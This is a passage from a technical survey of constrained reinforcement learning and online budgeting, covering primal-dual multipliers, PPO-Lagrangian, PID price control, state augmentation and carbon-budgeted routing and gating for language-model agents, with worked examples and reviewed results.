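Some resources recover, as when a battery recharges or a server frees memory at the end of a task. *Online Resource Allocation with Replenishable Budgets* gives a primal-dual method for this case. The controller receives each request with the reward and resource use of every possible response, then selects a response. Only future requests are uncertain, which makes the problem easier than full reinforcement learning.

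The controller normally picks the response with the highest reward after subtracting its resource use at current prices, then updates the prices. It can also idle, which earns nothing but restores at least $\beta$ units of every resource, and it must idle whenever any resource is below 1 unit. A response uses at most 1 unit of each resource, so no budget drops below zero, whatever the prices are. With $\beta = 0.1$, an empty resource returns to 1 unit after at most ten idle rounds. If idling restores nothing, the controller never resumes once a resource falls below 1 unit.

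The prices stay frozen during forced idling. Otherwise, each idle round would look like a frugal decision and lower the price, and the controller would overspend again as soon as it could act. With frozen prices and requests from a fixed distribution, the expected reward regret for $m$ resources is at most

$$\frac{2 + 12m\sqrt{T}}{\rho+\beta},$$

where $\rho$ is the initial budget per round. For one resource, $\rho = 0.5$ and 10,000 rounds, the bound is about 2,400 without replenishment and 1,200 with $\beta = 0.5$. The most anyone could earn is 10,000. The sum $\rho+\beta$ is again a Slater gap, because idling stays below the per-round budget by at least that amount. The controller can run without knowing $\beta$, though the bound is then looser.

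### Tracking a budget without a strict limit

A method can include the remaining budget in the state and still limit only expected cost, rather than impose a strict limit. *Beyond Hard Constraints* (Brahmanage and Kumar, 2026) does this without a multiplier. Its method learns from recorded data and allows an action only if the lowest achievable expected cost from there on fits the current budget.

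Subtracting each actual cost from this budget works in a deterministic environment but can fail when outcomes are random. Suppose the budget is 10, and an action costs 2 and then leads with equal probability to a state that needs 4 more units or one that needs 10. The expected total is 9, so the controller may take the action. Subtraction then leaves 8 units, so no action is permitted in the state that needs 10.

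Brahmanage and Kumar therefore carry over only the expected surplus, which is 1 unit here. The new budget is 5 in the good state and 11 in the bad one, so the controller can always continue. Their theorem covers only the expected cost, which stays within 10 units, but an unlucky run may use 13 and would drain a 10-unit battery before finishing.

The tests covered 38 benchmark tasks in three groups. Average cost was between 57% and 81% of the limit in each group, but results varied widely. In one task, the mean was 0.79 times the limit, with a reported spread of 2.10. If that is a standard deviation, at least one result must have exceeded five times the limit. In a navigation test based on ship records from the Singapore Strait, the method completed 88% of voyages, compared with 73% for the next best method. But it came too close to other ships more often than the three comparison methods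 did, though less often than the recorded human crews.

### Where the limit comes from

In several of these designs a price decides how to use the budget well, but something else keeps consumption within it.

| Design | What stays within budget | What enforces it |
|---|---|---|
| Price alone | Total expected use, apart from an excess of order $\sqrt{T}$ | The price |
| Bandits with knapsacks | Total actual use | The stop |
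| Planning on a reduced budget | Total actual use, with high probability | The reserve |
| Smallest safe budget for each action | Actual use in every run | A ban on actions that could overspend |
| Penalty after the budget runs out | Actual use in every run, if the penalty is infinite | A steep price in training |
| Replenishable budget | Actual use at every moment | A temporary stop |
| Carrying over the expected surplus | Expected use per run | A ban on actions with too high an expected cost |

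## Training neural-network policies with a multiplier

Most algorithms with a proven bound keep a table with an entry for every state and action. A robot that reads dozens of sensors, or an agent whose state is a long text, has too many states for such a table. Deep reinforcement learning replaces the table with a neural network, whose parameters $\theta$ determine the action probabilities in all states at once. The multiplier also works with a neural-network policy, but most of the earlier proofs don't apply to one.

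### The PPO-Lagrangian loop

The usual method, PPO-Lagrangian, adds a multiplier to proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a widely used training algorithm from 2017. One iteration goes as follows.

1. The current policy runs for a batch of steps, and the algorithm computes the average cost per episode, $\hat J_C$.
2. Two further networks, the *critics*, estimate how much reward and cost are still to come from each state. Comparing these estimates with what happened gives the *advantages* $A_r$ and $A_c$, the extra reward and cost of an action relative to the policy's average in that state.
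3. The algorithm combines them into one priced advantage, $A = (A_r - \lambda A_c)/(1+\lambda)$.
4. Gradient steps on $\theta$ make actions with positive $A$ more likely and the others less likely. PPO removes the incentive to change any action's probability by more than a set percentage per iteration, often 10 or 20%.
5. The multiplier moves to $[\lambda + \eta(\hat J_C - B)]_+$.

If the two-mode factory runs dirty half the time, dirty production has a reward advantage of 2 and a cost advantage of 1.5. Its priced advantage is 0.83 at a price of 0.5, so training makes dirty production more likely, but at a price of 2 it falls to −0.33 and training makes dirty production less likely.

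Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel (2020), in *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods*, divide the policy objective by $1+\lambda$ because a large multiplier would otherwise change the parameters too much. They keep separate critics for reward and cost because the multiplier may change rapidly. *Lagrangian Methods*, part of the documentation for the SafePO software library, shows a configuration with a cost limit of 25, a starting multiplier of 0.001 and a step size of 0.035. Under the plain multiplier update, a single batch with an average cost of 50 would raise the multiplier to 0.876 and give cost 47% of the weight in the next policy update.

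### What is left of the proofs

OptPrimalDual-CMDP relies on visit counts for its optimistic estimates. In a large task the learner may never see the same state twice, so PPO-Lagrangian uses no counts or bonuses. It explores only because its policy is random, and its critics can overestimate or underestimate. The mirror descent step in OptPrimalDual-CMDP also updates each state separately, whereas a gradient step on shared parameters can change the actions in states outside the batch. The usual implementation of PPO-Lagrangian does not use the Slater gap to cap the multiplier.

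One part of the violation proof still holds for neural-network policies, because it only requires adding up the multiplier's updates. Under the plain update, measured weak violation is at most $(\lambda_{\text{end}} - \lambda_{\text{start}})/\eta$. With SafePO's settings, a run that ends at a multiplier of 1 has a measured total of at most 28.5 over all iterations. This bound can be computed only after the run, since no theorem limits how high the multiplier will climb. It also doesn't account for measurement error.

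### Why a small duality gap does not make training reliable

Paternain and colleagues extended strong duality to neural networks. Let $P$ be the best reward any policy can earn within the budget, and $P_\theta$ the best reward a policy that the network can represent can earn. Let $D_\theta$ be the value of the network's dual problem, that is, its best priced value at the price where that value is lowest. Then

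$$P_\theta \le D_\theta \le P.$$

The first inequality, $P_\theta \le D_\theta$, holds in any constrained problem. The second, $D_\theta \le P$, holds because the network can represent only some policies. For any multiplier, the maximum of the Lagrangian over those policies is at most its maximum over all policies, and by strong duality the smallest value of the latter across multipliers is $P$. The duality gap $D_\theta - P_\theta$ is therefore at most $P - P_\theta$, the reward lost by using a network.

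To bound this loss, Paternain and colleagues assume that the network can imitate any policy so closely that, in every state, the absolute differences between their action probabilities add up to at most $\epsilon$. For a never-ending task with discount factor $\gamma$, the absolute differences in how often they visit each state and action then add up to at most $\epsilon/(1-\gamma)$. A network that imitates the best policy for a slightly tighter budget therefore stays within the real budget and loses little reward. At $\gamma = 0.99$, the bound on the total difference in visit frequencies is 0.1 for $\epsilon = 0.001$. For $\epsilon = 0.02$ it is 2, the largest difference possible, so the bound guarantees nothing.

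The result guarantees that a good network and a suitable multiplier exist, but not that training will find either. Computing the dual value at a given multiplier requires finding the best policy for that multiplier, which Paternain and colleagues call intractable for general policies. Gradient training may stop at a much worse policy.

The earlier furnace example has such a trap. Suppose heating the furnace on Monday costs 1 and firing a hot furnace on Tuesday earns 10. A policy that heats with probability $x$ and fires with probability $y$ earns $10xy - x$ on average, and the best policy earns 9. If training starts at $x = 0.01$ and $y = 0.05$, heating earns 0.5 on average but costs 1, so the gradient reduces $x$. Then $x$ reaches zero before $y$ has risen much, and after that neither probability rises. The factory stays idle and earns nothing, and the multiplier doesn't change this because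 an idle factory is within its budget.

*Adaptive Primal-Dual Method for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Onyejizu and colleagues, 2024) proves that its method converges by assuming that the Lagrangian, written as a loss, is strongly convex in the network's parameters. This assumption rules out suboptimal local minima, but neural networks do not generally satisfy it.

### PID control of the price

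Stooke and colleagues treated the multiplier's oscillation as an engineering problem. The usual update is an *integral controller*, which sets the multiplier from accumulated overspend and so reacts late. In their plots, the multiplier trails the cost by a quarter of a cycle, as it does in the two-mode factory.

Their remedy is PID control, which is common in industry and adds a proportional and a derivative term to the integral. With $\Delta_k = \hat J_{C,k} - B$ for the latest overspend and $I_k = [I_{k-1} + \Delta_k]_+$ for the accumulated one, the price is

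$$\lambda_k = \big[K_P\,\Delta_k + K_I\, I_k + K_D\,[\hat J_{C,k} - \hat J_{C,k-1}]_+\big]_+ .$$

The proportional term raises the multiplier only while cost is over budget. The derivative term raises it whenever cost is increasing, even below the budget, so it can act before a violation. Setting $K_P = K_D = 0$ gives the usual method. The integral term is still necessary because, with only a proportional term and $K_P = 1$, the two-mode factory would have to exceed its budget by 1.33 units in every episode to keep the multiplier at its optimal value of 4/3.

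The factory also shows how the damping works. Let $x$ be the share of dirty production, and let mirror descent and the integral term use the same small step $\eta$. With time in units of $1/\eta$ episodes, small swings around the optimum follow

$$\ddot x + \tfrac94 K_P\,\dot x + \tfrac94\big(x - \tfrac12\big) = 0,$$

which is the equation of a pendulum with friction. Without a proportional term there is no friction and the swings never fade. With $K_P = 0.1$, each swing is about 38% smaller than the one a full cycle before, and with $K_P = 1$ the swings all but vanish within one cycle. Unlike regularisation, the proportional term is zero at the optimum and so doesn't move it.

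This calculation uses exact emissions. Working in continuous time, Stooke and colleagues show more generally that a proportional term can add damping but not remove it, while a derivative term may cause instability. They do not prove a bound on constraint violations.

### The 2020 experiments

Stooke and colleagues tested the method in Safety Gym, a set of simulated tasks in which a robot earns reward for reaching a series of goals and incurs a cost for touching hazards. The robots ranged from a simple point to a four-legged machine with 12 joints. Each episode had 1,000 steps, and the cost limits in the four main tasks were 25, 50, 50 and 200 per episode. They used the batches to estimate strong violation during training. Each result is the average of four runs.

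Raising the integral gain $K_I$ alone made the oscillations shorter and smaller, but very high values also reduced reward. At $K_I = 0.1$ the multiplier jumped between extremes, so the policy kept switching between pursuing reward and avoiding cost. Adding a proportional term with a coefficient of 0.25 or 1 reduced total violation in all four tasks for every $K_I$ below 0.1, and reward stayed high over most of that range. In a task with a cost limit of 200, adding a derivative term also removed the initial overshoot.

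To reduce the effect of noise, the controller also smoothed both added terms over many iterations and measured the change in cost over 15 iterations instead of one. *CSPO* (2026) lists the extra settings as the method's drawback.

### Step sizes and units

The optimal multiplier also depends on the units of reward. If the factory reports profit in cents instead of euros, its optimal multiplier (the carbon price) is 100 times as high, and an unchanged controller takes about 100 times as long to reach it. Stooke and colleagues addressed this by rescaling the cost gradient to match the length of the reward gradient. With this change, training on a task progressed almost identically whether they multiplied all rewards by 0.1, 1 or 10.

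The best learning rate for the policy also depends on the multiplier. In a simulated driving task with a cost limit of 10, Chen and colleagues found that a learning rate of 0.0006 worked better than 0.0003 at a fixed multiplier of 1, but 0.0003 worked better at a multiplier of 5. With the lower rate and a multiplier of 1, the policy failed to meet the limit. They therefore reduce the learning rate as the multiplier rises. In four environments, this did as well as or better than constant rates. According to *Lagrangian Methods*, part of the documentation for another library, OmniSafe, a high starting multiplier or step size can reduce reward, while low values can lead to violations.

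### Newer comparisons of update rules

Later tests did not confirm a general advantage for PID. Sootla and colleagues, who compared methods on training data as Stooke and colleagues had, found no significant difference between PID and the plain update even after considerable tuning. In one car navigation task, the average cost was 13.7 with PID and 16.7 without it, but the cost that 1% of runs exceeded was 83 with PID and 64 without it.

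Spoor, Serra-Gómez and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Practical Understanding of Lagrangian Methods in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, ran a larger comparison on eight tasks, with ten random seeds and 35 million steps per run. They first trained policies with 25 fixed multipliers between 0.1 and 10 to find the best one for each limit, then compared that multiplier with the plain gradient update and PID. These are the average costs in the four navigation tasks.

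| Task | Cost limit | Best fixed multiplier | Gradient update | PID |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Circle | 10 | 3.9 | 9.6 | 4.1 |
| Goal | 10 | 8.5 | 9.1 | 27.5 |
| Button | 10 | 11.4 | 7.8 | 15.6 |
| Push | 10 | 11.9 | 8.9 | 10.7 |
| Circle | 25 | 4.8 | 19.9 | 23.4 |
| Goal | 25 | 25.5 | 25.5 | 30.8 |
| Button | 25 | 14.1 | 26.7 | 24.9 |
| Push | 25 | 28.1 | 25.4 | 20.4 |

At a limit of 10, the gradient update met the budget in all four tasks, while PID met it in one. At 25, PID met the budget in three tasks. The gradient update met it in one, though it exceeded the budget only slightly in the others. Spoor and colleagues conclude that no update rule is consistently best and that the ranking depends on the limit.

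The comparison barely tests damping, however, because Spoor and colleagues set $K_P$ to 0.0001 and $K_D$ to zero. Even the overspend of 17.5 in the Goal task adds only 0.002 to the multiplier, so the method they tested was in effect a slow integral controller. They also averaged costs over the last 5% of training, so the figures describe nearly finished policies and exclude overspending earlier in training.

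Two 2026 papers propose new rules for updating the multiplier. *Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods* adds an estimate of the disturbances that push cost off target, and treats the plain and PID updates as special cases. *Structural Dual Adaptation for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, by Yu, Song and colleagues, addresses the multiplier's tendency to jump between extremes. For a fixed policy, the Lagrangian is linear in the multiplier, so the multiplier's exact best response is either zero or its cap. The paper modifies the objective to allow values in between, and average cost met the budget in all six of its test settings.

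### Carbon quotas in a supply chain

*Carbon Trading Supply Chain Management Based on Constrained Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Wang and Yang, 2025) applies PPO-Lagrangian to simulated companies that receive a carbon quota. In each period, a company decides how much stock to order and how many allowances to buy or sell at a fixed contract price. Its state includes inventory, demand, past orders and the remaining quota. The multiplier rises when estimated emissions exceed the quota, and running short of quota also incurs a fixed penalty.

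Wang and Yang report that the method outperformed a standard rule that restocks to a set level whenever stock falls below a threshold. They also found that a higher contract price for carbon raised companies' costs. They present the results as charts and report no measure of how far companies exceeded their quotas during training.

The model also limits what we can conclude about emissions from the results. It assumes that emissions are a fixed share of business costs, so a company can't switch to cleaner production. Because companies can buy allowances, the quota does not cap their emissions. If the two-mode factory could buy allowances at 1 per unit, it would run in its dirty mode all the time, pay 1.5 for the excess and earn 8.5 instead of 8. Its shadow price would fall from 4/3 to the market price of 1, much as if it paid a carbon tax.

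### Temperature limits in a power plant

In *A Safe Reinforcement Learning Algorithm for Supervisory Control of Power Plants*, Sun, Khairy and colleagues (2024) trained a controller for a simulated 320-megawatt nuclear reactor. The controller must adjust power output to follow grid demand while keeping one temperature above a minimum and another below a maximum. Each step outside a limit adds 1 to the violation total. Because the full simulator takes days to run a single scenario, they trained the controller on a fast approximation, using 21,600 episodes.

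Their multiplier never falls, which prevents oscillation but makes any overshoot permanent. In the earlier run of the two-mode factory, this multiplier would climb to 1.5 and stay there, so the factory would run clean from then on, earning 6 per episode instead of 8.

On 30 test episodes, the final policy spent 0.15% of the time outside a limit. With fixed multipliers from 0.1 to 0.5, this share ranged from 37% down to 0.33%. A version of the network with a memory of past states spent 8% of the time outside a limit, so the choice of network mattered more than the choice between a learned multiplier and a good fixed one. These percentages cover only trained policies. Sun and colleagues' plots of costs during training show that early policies followed demand and broke the limits. When they moved the controller to the full simulator, its actions began to oscillate as a temperature approached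 its limit, which destabilised other parts of the plant.

Even an average of 0.15% unsafe steps is far too high to guarantee that most runs are entirely safe. Paternain and colleagues show that at least 95% of runs are entirely safe if the average share of unsafe steps is at most 5% divided by the number of steps in a run. For the plant's 2,250 steps, this limit is about 0.002%.

### Pricing the chance of overspending

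A multiplier can also act on the probability that a run goes over budget. Lamb, Golinski and colleagues (2026) do this in *Rewards for Budget-Aware Multi-Turn Agents That Adapt to Arbitrary Test-Time Constraints* for language-model agents with a budget of steps, tool calls or generated tokens. They trained Qwen3.5 models with 4 and 9 billion parameters on office-type tasks in simulated apps and on a grid world. The agent sees its total and remaining budget at every turn. For each environment and resource, one policy learns to handle six budgets.

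For each budget $b$, at most 5% of runs should overspend. A run receives a reward of 1 if it completes its task, minus a penalty $\Lambda_b$ if it overspends. The penalty rises when more than 5% of the latest runs at that budget overspend, and falls when fewer do. A single penalty for all budgets would let the agent overspend often on tight budgets and make up for it by rarely overspending on generous ones. The penalty is capped at 1 so that a successful run that overspends never scores below a failed run that stays within budget.

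The training algorithm compares eight runs of the same task with the same budget and reinforces those that score above average. If all eight exceed the budget, the multiplier lowers every score by the same amount, so the comparison doesn't change, however large the multiplier is. Lamb and colleagues therefore also tested combining the multiplier with a second penalty that grows with the size of the excess. Under this penalty, a run 10% over budget loses 0.05 and one 90% over loses 0.45, so the agent can still learn which was better. In this version, the multiplier cannot exceed 0.5.

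The evaluation measured how often the trained agents completed unseen tasks within budget. Each training method's gap to the best method at each budget was then averaged over eight combinations of model, environment and resource.

| Treatment of overspending in training | Average gap to the best method, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Cut the run off at the budget | 7.56 |
| Let it finish and charge the learned price | 7.46 |
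| Let it finish and charge only for the size of the excess | 14.01 |
| Let it finish and give it no reward | 3.33 |
| Let it finish and charge both the price and the excess | 2.92 |

The learned multiplier alone was hardly better than the cut-off. Giving no reward to runs that went over budget, which needs no multiplier, closed more than half the gap. One likely reason is that a cut-off removes everything the agent does after passing the budget, so training can't discourage it. The combined penalty had the smallest gap, but it beat the zero-reward rule by only 0.4 points, too little to show which is better. Most results come from a single training run, and three runs with the penalty for size alone differed by about 10 points at some budgets.

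Training changed how many tool calls the agents made per step. Under a budget of 10 steps, agents trained with the better methods made about 1.9 calls per step, compared with 1.5 or 1.6 under a budget of 32 steps. An agent trained only to complete tasks made about one call per step under either budget.

These results are for trained agents and do not measure total overspending during training. They also count a success only if the agent achieves it within budget, as if every deployed agent were stopped when its budget ran out. Without such a cut-off, no method kept every run within budget. Once a multiplier reaches its cap, the agent can continue to overspend in more than 5% of runs, and Lamb and colleagues conclude that a strict budget still requires a cut-off.

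## Running the multiplier after training: carbon budgets in computing

After training, the developer usually saves the network's parameters, discards the multiplier and deploys a fixed policy. This removes the only part of a primal-dual method that responds to actual spending. Suppose the two-mode factory freezes the policy it used in the seventh episode of its earlier run, when the price was 1.2. It then runs dirty in every episode and exceeds its budget by 1,500 units over 1,000 episodes. If it freezes the policy from the eighth episode instead, it runs clean in every episode and leaves much of its budget unused. If it had kept updating the price, its total excess would never have risen above 7.5 units.

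Damping reduces the frozen error but doesn't remove it. The regularised factory's small permanent overspend would still add up to 130 units over 1,000 episodes.

### One policy for every price

Calvo-Fullana and colleagues keep updating the multiplier $\lambda$ after training by making it an input to the policy, a method they call state augmentation. During training, the algorithm samples many combinations of state and multiplier, and uses ordinary reinforcement learning to maximise $r - \lambda(c - B)$ for all of them, where $B$ is the budget per step. It doesn't adjust $\lambda$ at this stage. Training produces a single network $\pi(s,\lambda)$ that gives a policy for each value of $\lambda$.

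In operation, the network's parameters stay fixed. The controller starts at a price of zero, acts for $T_0$ steps, and then updates the price from what it has actually used:

$$\lambda_{k+1} = \Big[\lambda_k + \frac{\eta}{T_0}\sum_{t=kT_0}^{(k+1)T_0-1}(c_t - B)\Big]_+ .$$

The guarantee described earlier, that long-run average use stays within budget and average reward is close to the optimum, applies to this loop. It doesn't cover any particular day or month, and it assumes that training has found a best policy for every price, which a real network only approximates. *Scalable Constrained Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning via State Augmentation and Consensus* (2026) presents a version for several cooperating agents and includes this error in its bound on violation.

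In a simulation, Calvo-Fullana and colleagues required an agent to spend at least 20%, 15%, 10% and 5% of its time in four regions. All 100 test runs of 200,000 steps met all four requirements.

Continuing full primal-dual training in operation would give similar long-run averages, but it is harder. The controller would have to estimate policy gradients from live data, and the critics that normally reduce the noise in these estimates work best when the policy settles down, which here it may never do. The network also has to relearn its behaviour each time the price crosses a threshold. In the example with a hub and two regions, the price crossed the threshold after about 382,000 rollouts of 10 steps, but the policy switched only after about 390,000. The price kept rising in the meantime, which made the temporary violation larger. The state-augmented policy switched as soon as the price crossed,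 because it had already learned what to do on both sides. (The primal-dual run used a price step 200 times smaller, so the two delays aren't directly comparable.)

A recent application comes from mobile networks, where operators save energy by switching off radio cells. Ko, Jeong and Hong (2026), in *State-Augmented Learning for Post-Deployment Adaptation of Coexisting O-RAN Applications*, limit the average share of users with poor service to a target $V^\star$. Their earlier method discarded the multiplier after training, so every new target needed a new policy, and in light traffic the fixed policy left cells on unnecessarily. The new method, ATTUNE, measures the share $\hat V_n$ of poorly served users in each period and multiplies the price by $\exp(\alpha(\hat V_n - V^\star)/V^\star)$. While the price stays inside its permitted range, taking logarithms and adding up gives

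$$\frac1N\sum_{n=1}^{N}(\hat V_n - V^\star) = \frac{V^\star}{\alpha N}\log\frac{\lambda_{N+1}}{\lambda_1}.$$

For example, if $\alpha = 0.1$ and the price rises tenfold over 1,000 periods, the average overshoot is 2.3% of the target. If the price stays at its upper limit, the formula no longer holds and the overshoot can persist.

In simulations, one ATTUNE policy saved about as much energy as three policies trained for separate targets, and about seven percentage points more than the earlier method in light traffic. The same cell-switching policy also has to work alongside a separate program that balances load between cells. In 20 new pairings of the two, average degradation stayed within half a percentage point of the target without retraining. Ko and colleagues had to set the target slightly lower, again as a safety margin, to keep all 20 below the limit.

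### GAR-PD: a rolling carbon budget for language models

A company that offers several language models can save energy by sending easy requests to small ones. *GAR* (Dasgupta, Sheshanarayana and colleagues, 2026) describes a router that does this under a carbon budget. Its primal-dual version, GAR-PD, uses predictors trained in advance and adjusts only the multiplier on the carbon constraint while it runs.

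For each request, the predictors estimate every model's chance of a correct answer $\hat p_m$, its emissions $\hat c_m$ and its 95th-percentile latency $\hat\ell_m$, the response time it should stay under 95% of the time. The emissions estimate is the expected energy use times the carbon intensity of the local grid. GAR-PD adds 10% to predicted emissions and 5% to predicted latency as margins. It then forms the set $\mathcal F_t$ of models that meet an accuracy floor and a latency limit $L$, and chooses

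$$m_t \in \arg\min_{m\in\mathcal F_t}\Big[\alpha_q(1-\hat p_m) + \alpha_\ell\frac{\hat\ell_m}{L} + \lambda_t\frac{\hat c_m}{B}\Big],$$

where $\alpha_q$ and $\alpha_\ell$ weight quality and speed. The budget $B$ applies to average emissions per request over the last $W = 100$ requests. After each answer, the router adds the new emissions $c_t$ to a running sum, drops the oldest entry, and updates the price with a step size of $\eta = 0.05$:

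$$S_t = S_{t-1} + c_t - c_{t-W}, \qquad \lambda_{t+1} = \Big[\lambda_t + \eta\,\frac{S_t - BW}{BW}\Big]_+ .$$

For the first 100 requests there is nothing to drop. If no model meets both service limits, GAR-PD picks the one that misses them by the least, giving accuracy priority over latency, and records its emissions as usual. The conditions for $\mathcal F_t$ do not include the carbon budget, so if only the largest model is accurate enough, the router uses it however large the multiplier is.

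The rolling sum also makes the price respond late. A plain update counts each request's overspend once, immediately, while GAR-PD counts it 100 times at a hundredth of the weight, so its effect arrives on average about 50 requests later. Suppose every request is alike and the router has the two-mode factory's options, a dirty mode that emits 4 units and a clean mode that emits 1, with a budget of 2.5 and the factory's profits as the measure of quality. The price stays at zero for the first 62 requests because the router compares a partly filled sum with the budget for a full window. After 192 dirty requests, the price is high enough for the router to switch, and from then on it alternates between blocks of 100 clean requests and 100 dirty ones. The rolling average reaches 4, or 60% over budget, at the end of each dirty block, and about half of all windows exceed the limit. A plain update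 with the same step size would alternate request by request and keep every later window exactly on budget.

A smaller step size would not shorten these blocks. But real requests differ from one another, so a rising $\lambda$ would move them to smaller models gradually. At GAR-PD's settings, the swings should fade if raising $\lambda$ by 1 lowers average emissions by less than about $B$.

Dasgupta and colleagues prove no bound on violation or regret for GAR-PD and leave the regret analysis to future work. A limited bound follows from adding up the price updates. After $T$ requests,

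$$\sum_{t=1}^{T}(c_t - B) \le \frac{B\,\lambda_{T+1}}{\eta} + \frac{W-1}{2}\,c_{\max},$$

where $c_{\max}$ is the highest emission from a single request. With $\eta = 0.05$ and a final price of 1, the total excess is at most 20 times $B$ plus the emissions of about 50 of the most polluting requests. But nothing limits the final price in advance, and a bound on the total doesn't keep each window within budget, which is what a rolling budget requires.

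*Adapter-Augmented Bandits for Online Multi-Constrained Multi-Modal Inference Scheduling* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) does give a regret guarantee for a related scheduler, which divides requests between a local device and cloud models, with multipliers on money and latency. The budgets are totals for the whole run, as in bandits with knapsacks, and the algorithm estimates in an initial phase how high the multipliers may need to go. GAR-PD has a rolling budget and no multiplier cap, so the guarantee doesn't carry over.

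### What the GAR-PD tests measured

The test workload was 4,800 questions from six standard benchmarks covering general knowledge, mathematics, reading and common sense. The pool had five models with 7 to 70 billion parameters.

| Router | Accuracy | CO₂ per request | Latency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always the largest model | 74.1% | 2.750 g | 426 ms |
| Always the smallest model | 59.2% | 0.476 g | 769 ms |
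| Highest predicted accuracy within the service limits | 74.3% | 2.474 g | 981 ms |
| GAR with a fixed cap per request | 69.2% | 0.694 g | 670 ms |
| GAR-PD | 73.7% | 0.712 g | 703 ms |

GAR-PD emitted 74% less carbon than the largest model at almost the same accuracy, though it was slower. It was 4.5 percentage points more accurate than the fixed cap and emitted 3% more carbon.

It is unclear whether GAR-PD met its budget, because Dasgupta and colleagues set the budget to 65% of a baseline's emissions without saying which baseline, and they don't report how many windows exceeded it. If the baseline was the largest model, the budget was about 1.79 g. Average emissions were then so far below it that the multiplier was probably zero most of the time, and the reduction in emissions came from something else. If the baseline was the oracle router they tested, which knows in advance how each model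 will do and emitted 1.036 g, the budget was 0.67 g, and GAR-PD's average emissions exceeded it by 6%.

The models answered real questions, but the carbon figures were calculated from an energy estimate for each model, and no live users were involved. The questions were also independent, whereas most real traffic consists of conversations. A model that has served a conversation keeps intermediate results for the conversation's history, and a different model has to recompute them. *Context Is Not Free* (Zhang, Yan and colleagues, 2026) calculates the emissions from this recomputation for 2,000 recorded conversations. For histories of 4,000 to 8,000 tokens (word fragments), it raised a request's emissions by a median of 231%. GAR's choice rule omits these emissions, so in a long conversation it may switch to a model that looks cleaner but emits more than the current one would.

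### Bounding every step against a trusted policy

Many data centres already have a scheduling rule that operators trust. Yang, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Anytime-Competitive Reinforcement Learning with Policy Prior*, use such a rule, the prior, as the yardstick for a limit that holds at every step $h$ of every episode:

$$\sum_{i=1}^{h} c_i \;\le\; (1+\kappa)\sum_{i=1}^{h} c_i^{\dagger} + h\,b .$$

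Here $c_i^\dagger$ is the cost the prior would have incurred under the same random events, and the operator chooses the tolerances $\kappa$ and $b$. The controller can't observe $c_i^\dagger$, because it has taken different actions and reached different states. It therefore needs bounds, known in advance, on how much a change in an action can affect costs and later states, and on how far apart two runs of the prior can drift after a disturbance.

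From these limits, the algorithm calculates the most that a deviation from the prior's action could add to total cost, now and later, and keeps an allowance for it. Each step adds $\kappa\epsilon + b$ to the allowance, where $\epsilon$ is the lowest possible cost of a step. If each step adds 4 units and a deviation of 1 kWh could add up to 8 units of cost, the first action may differ from the prior's by at most 0.5 kWh. If the controller doesn't use its allowance, it can deviate further in the next step. When the learned policy proposes an action outside the permitted range, the algorithm replaces it with the nearest permitted one.

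This check works for any policy, even an untrained network, so it could also be applied to a policy with a multiplier, although Yang and colleagues don't test that combination. The prior and the tolerances determine how strict the limit is. At $\kappa = 5$ and $b = 6$, values from one of their experiments, the controller may incur six times the prior's cost plus 6 units per step. An operator with an absolute budget would need a prior and tolerances for which the right-hand side never exceeds that budget.

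Staying close to the prior also reduces reward. The regret bound over $T$ episodes has a term of order $\sqrt T$ from learning and a term proportional to $T$ from the restriction. The linear term appears because regret is measured against the best policy that ignores the restriction. It disappears when the tolerances are wide enough to permit that policy's actions. Regret is of order $\sqrt T$ when measured against the best policy that the check allows.

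The main experiment simulates a data centre using 2019 records of Californian renewable power and of demand in Microsoft's Azure cloud. Carbon is part of the reward, and the limit applies to the backlog of unfinished work. Methods with the check never broke the limit in tests. A method that constrained only expected cost met its average limit but broke the step-by-step limit at rates of 27.5% with $\kappa = 2$ and 58.6% with $\kappa = 6$. A second simulation, of a small data centre with a battery, limits a carbon cost calculated as the square of the fossil energy used. Yang and colleagues report the lost reward for this simulation but not how often the comparison methods broke the carbon limit.

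### A gate before every action

An AI agent that works through a task with many model and tool calls can use ten times as much one day as the next. Besanson (2026), in *Green SARC*, places a gate in front of each call. The gate forecasts the call's token use $\hat c$ and carbon emissions $\hat e$, and lets it proceed only if

$$\hat c + q \le \text{remaining tokens} \qquad\text{and}\qquad \hat e \le \text{remaining carbon}.$$

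The margin $q$ comes from past forecast errors. With 99 recorded errors and a permitted risk of 5%, $q$ is the 95th smallest error. If new errors behave like old ones, a new call then has at most a 5% chance of using more than $\hat c + q$. The carbon forecast has no such margin. The agent's reward still penalizes token and carbon use, but only the gate enforces the limits. Like the methods that include the remaining budget in the state, the gate checks the remaining budget before every step.

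In a simulation with random costs, the gate used 99.9% of the budget and never exceeded it. A fixed penalty, tuned to meet the budget on average, exceeded it in 91.5% of runs. This is weaker evidence against multipliers than it looks, because the penalty did not change with spending during a run. If total spending had been spread evenly around the budget, about half the runs would have exceeded it, so the tuned penalty was probably slightly too low.

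Besanson also replayed 50,000 recorded requests to Azure's language models, using only their token counts. With a budget of half the usual consumption, no admitted call exceeded the remaining tokens, but the gate admitted only 36% of calls and 14% of the reconstructed tasks finished. The reported savings of 47–55% in tokens, money and carbon come from other measures, mainly shortening the text sent to the model, in runs where the budget was generous and the gate blocked no calls. A live comparison on 50 tasks is still only planned.

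Besanson also claims that adding the gate to a bandits-with-knapsacks algorithm leaves its regret at order $\sqrt{KT}$ for $K$ actions and $T$ rounds. The proof sketch measures regret against the best action that passes the gate, so it doesn't count the loss from blocking the best action overall.

With one large budget for the whole run, the omission matters little, since the gate blocks calls only when the budget is nearly gone. With a separate budget for each task, it can matter in every round. For a type of call it has rarely processed, Green SARC forecasts the worst case, which is the prompt plus the longest permitted answer. Suppose this forecast is 4,200 tokens, each task has a budget of 3,000, and the call would really use 500. The gate blocks the call, so its actual token use is never recorded and the forecast never improves. If the next best call is worth 0.4 less, the agent loses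 4,000 over 10,000 tasks, while $\sqrt{T}$ is only 100. The cautious controller that never lights the untested furnace has the same problem. The tests with tight budgets on simulated tasks could not reveal it, because Besanson trained the forecaster on separate data first.

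## Budgets when conditions change

A dual variable that keeps updating after training can respond when demand shifts or the power grid gets dirtier. But most existing bounds assume that each action in a given state uses the same amount of the resource, on average, throughout learning. If that amount changes, or if a unit of the resource yields more reward at some times than at others, the learner must also decide how much of its budget to save without knowing future conditions.

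### Spend now or save for later

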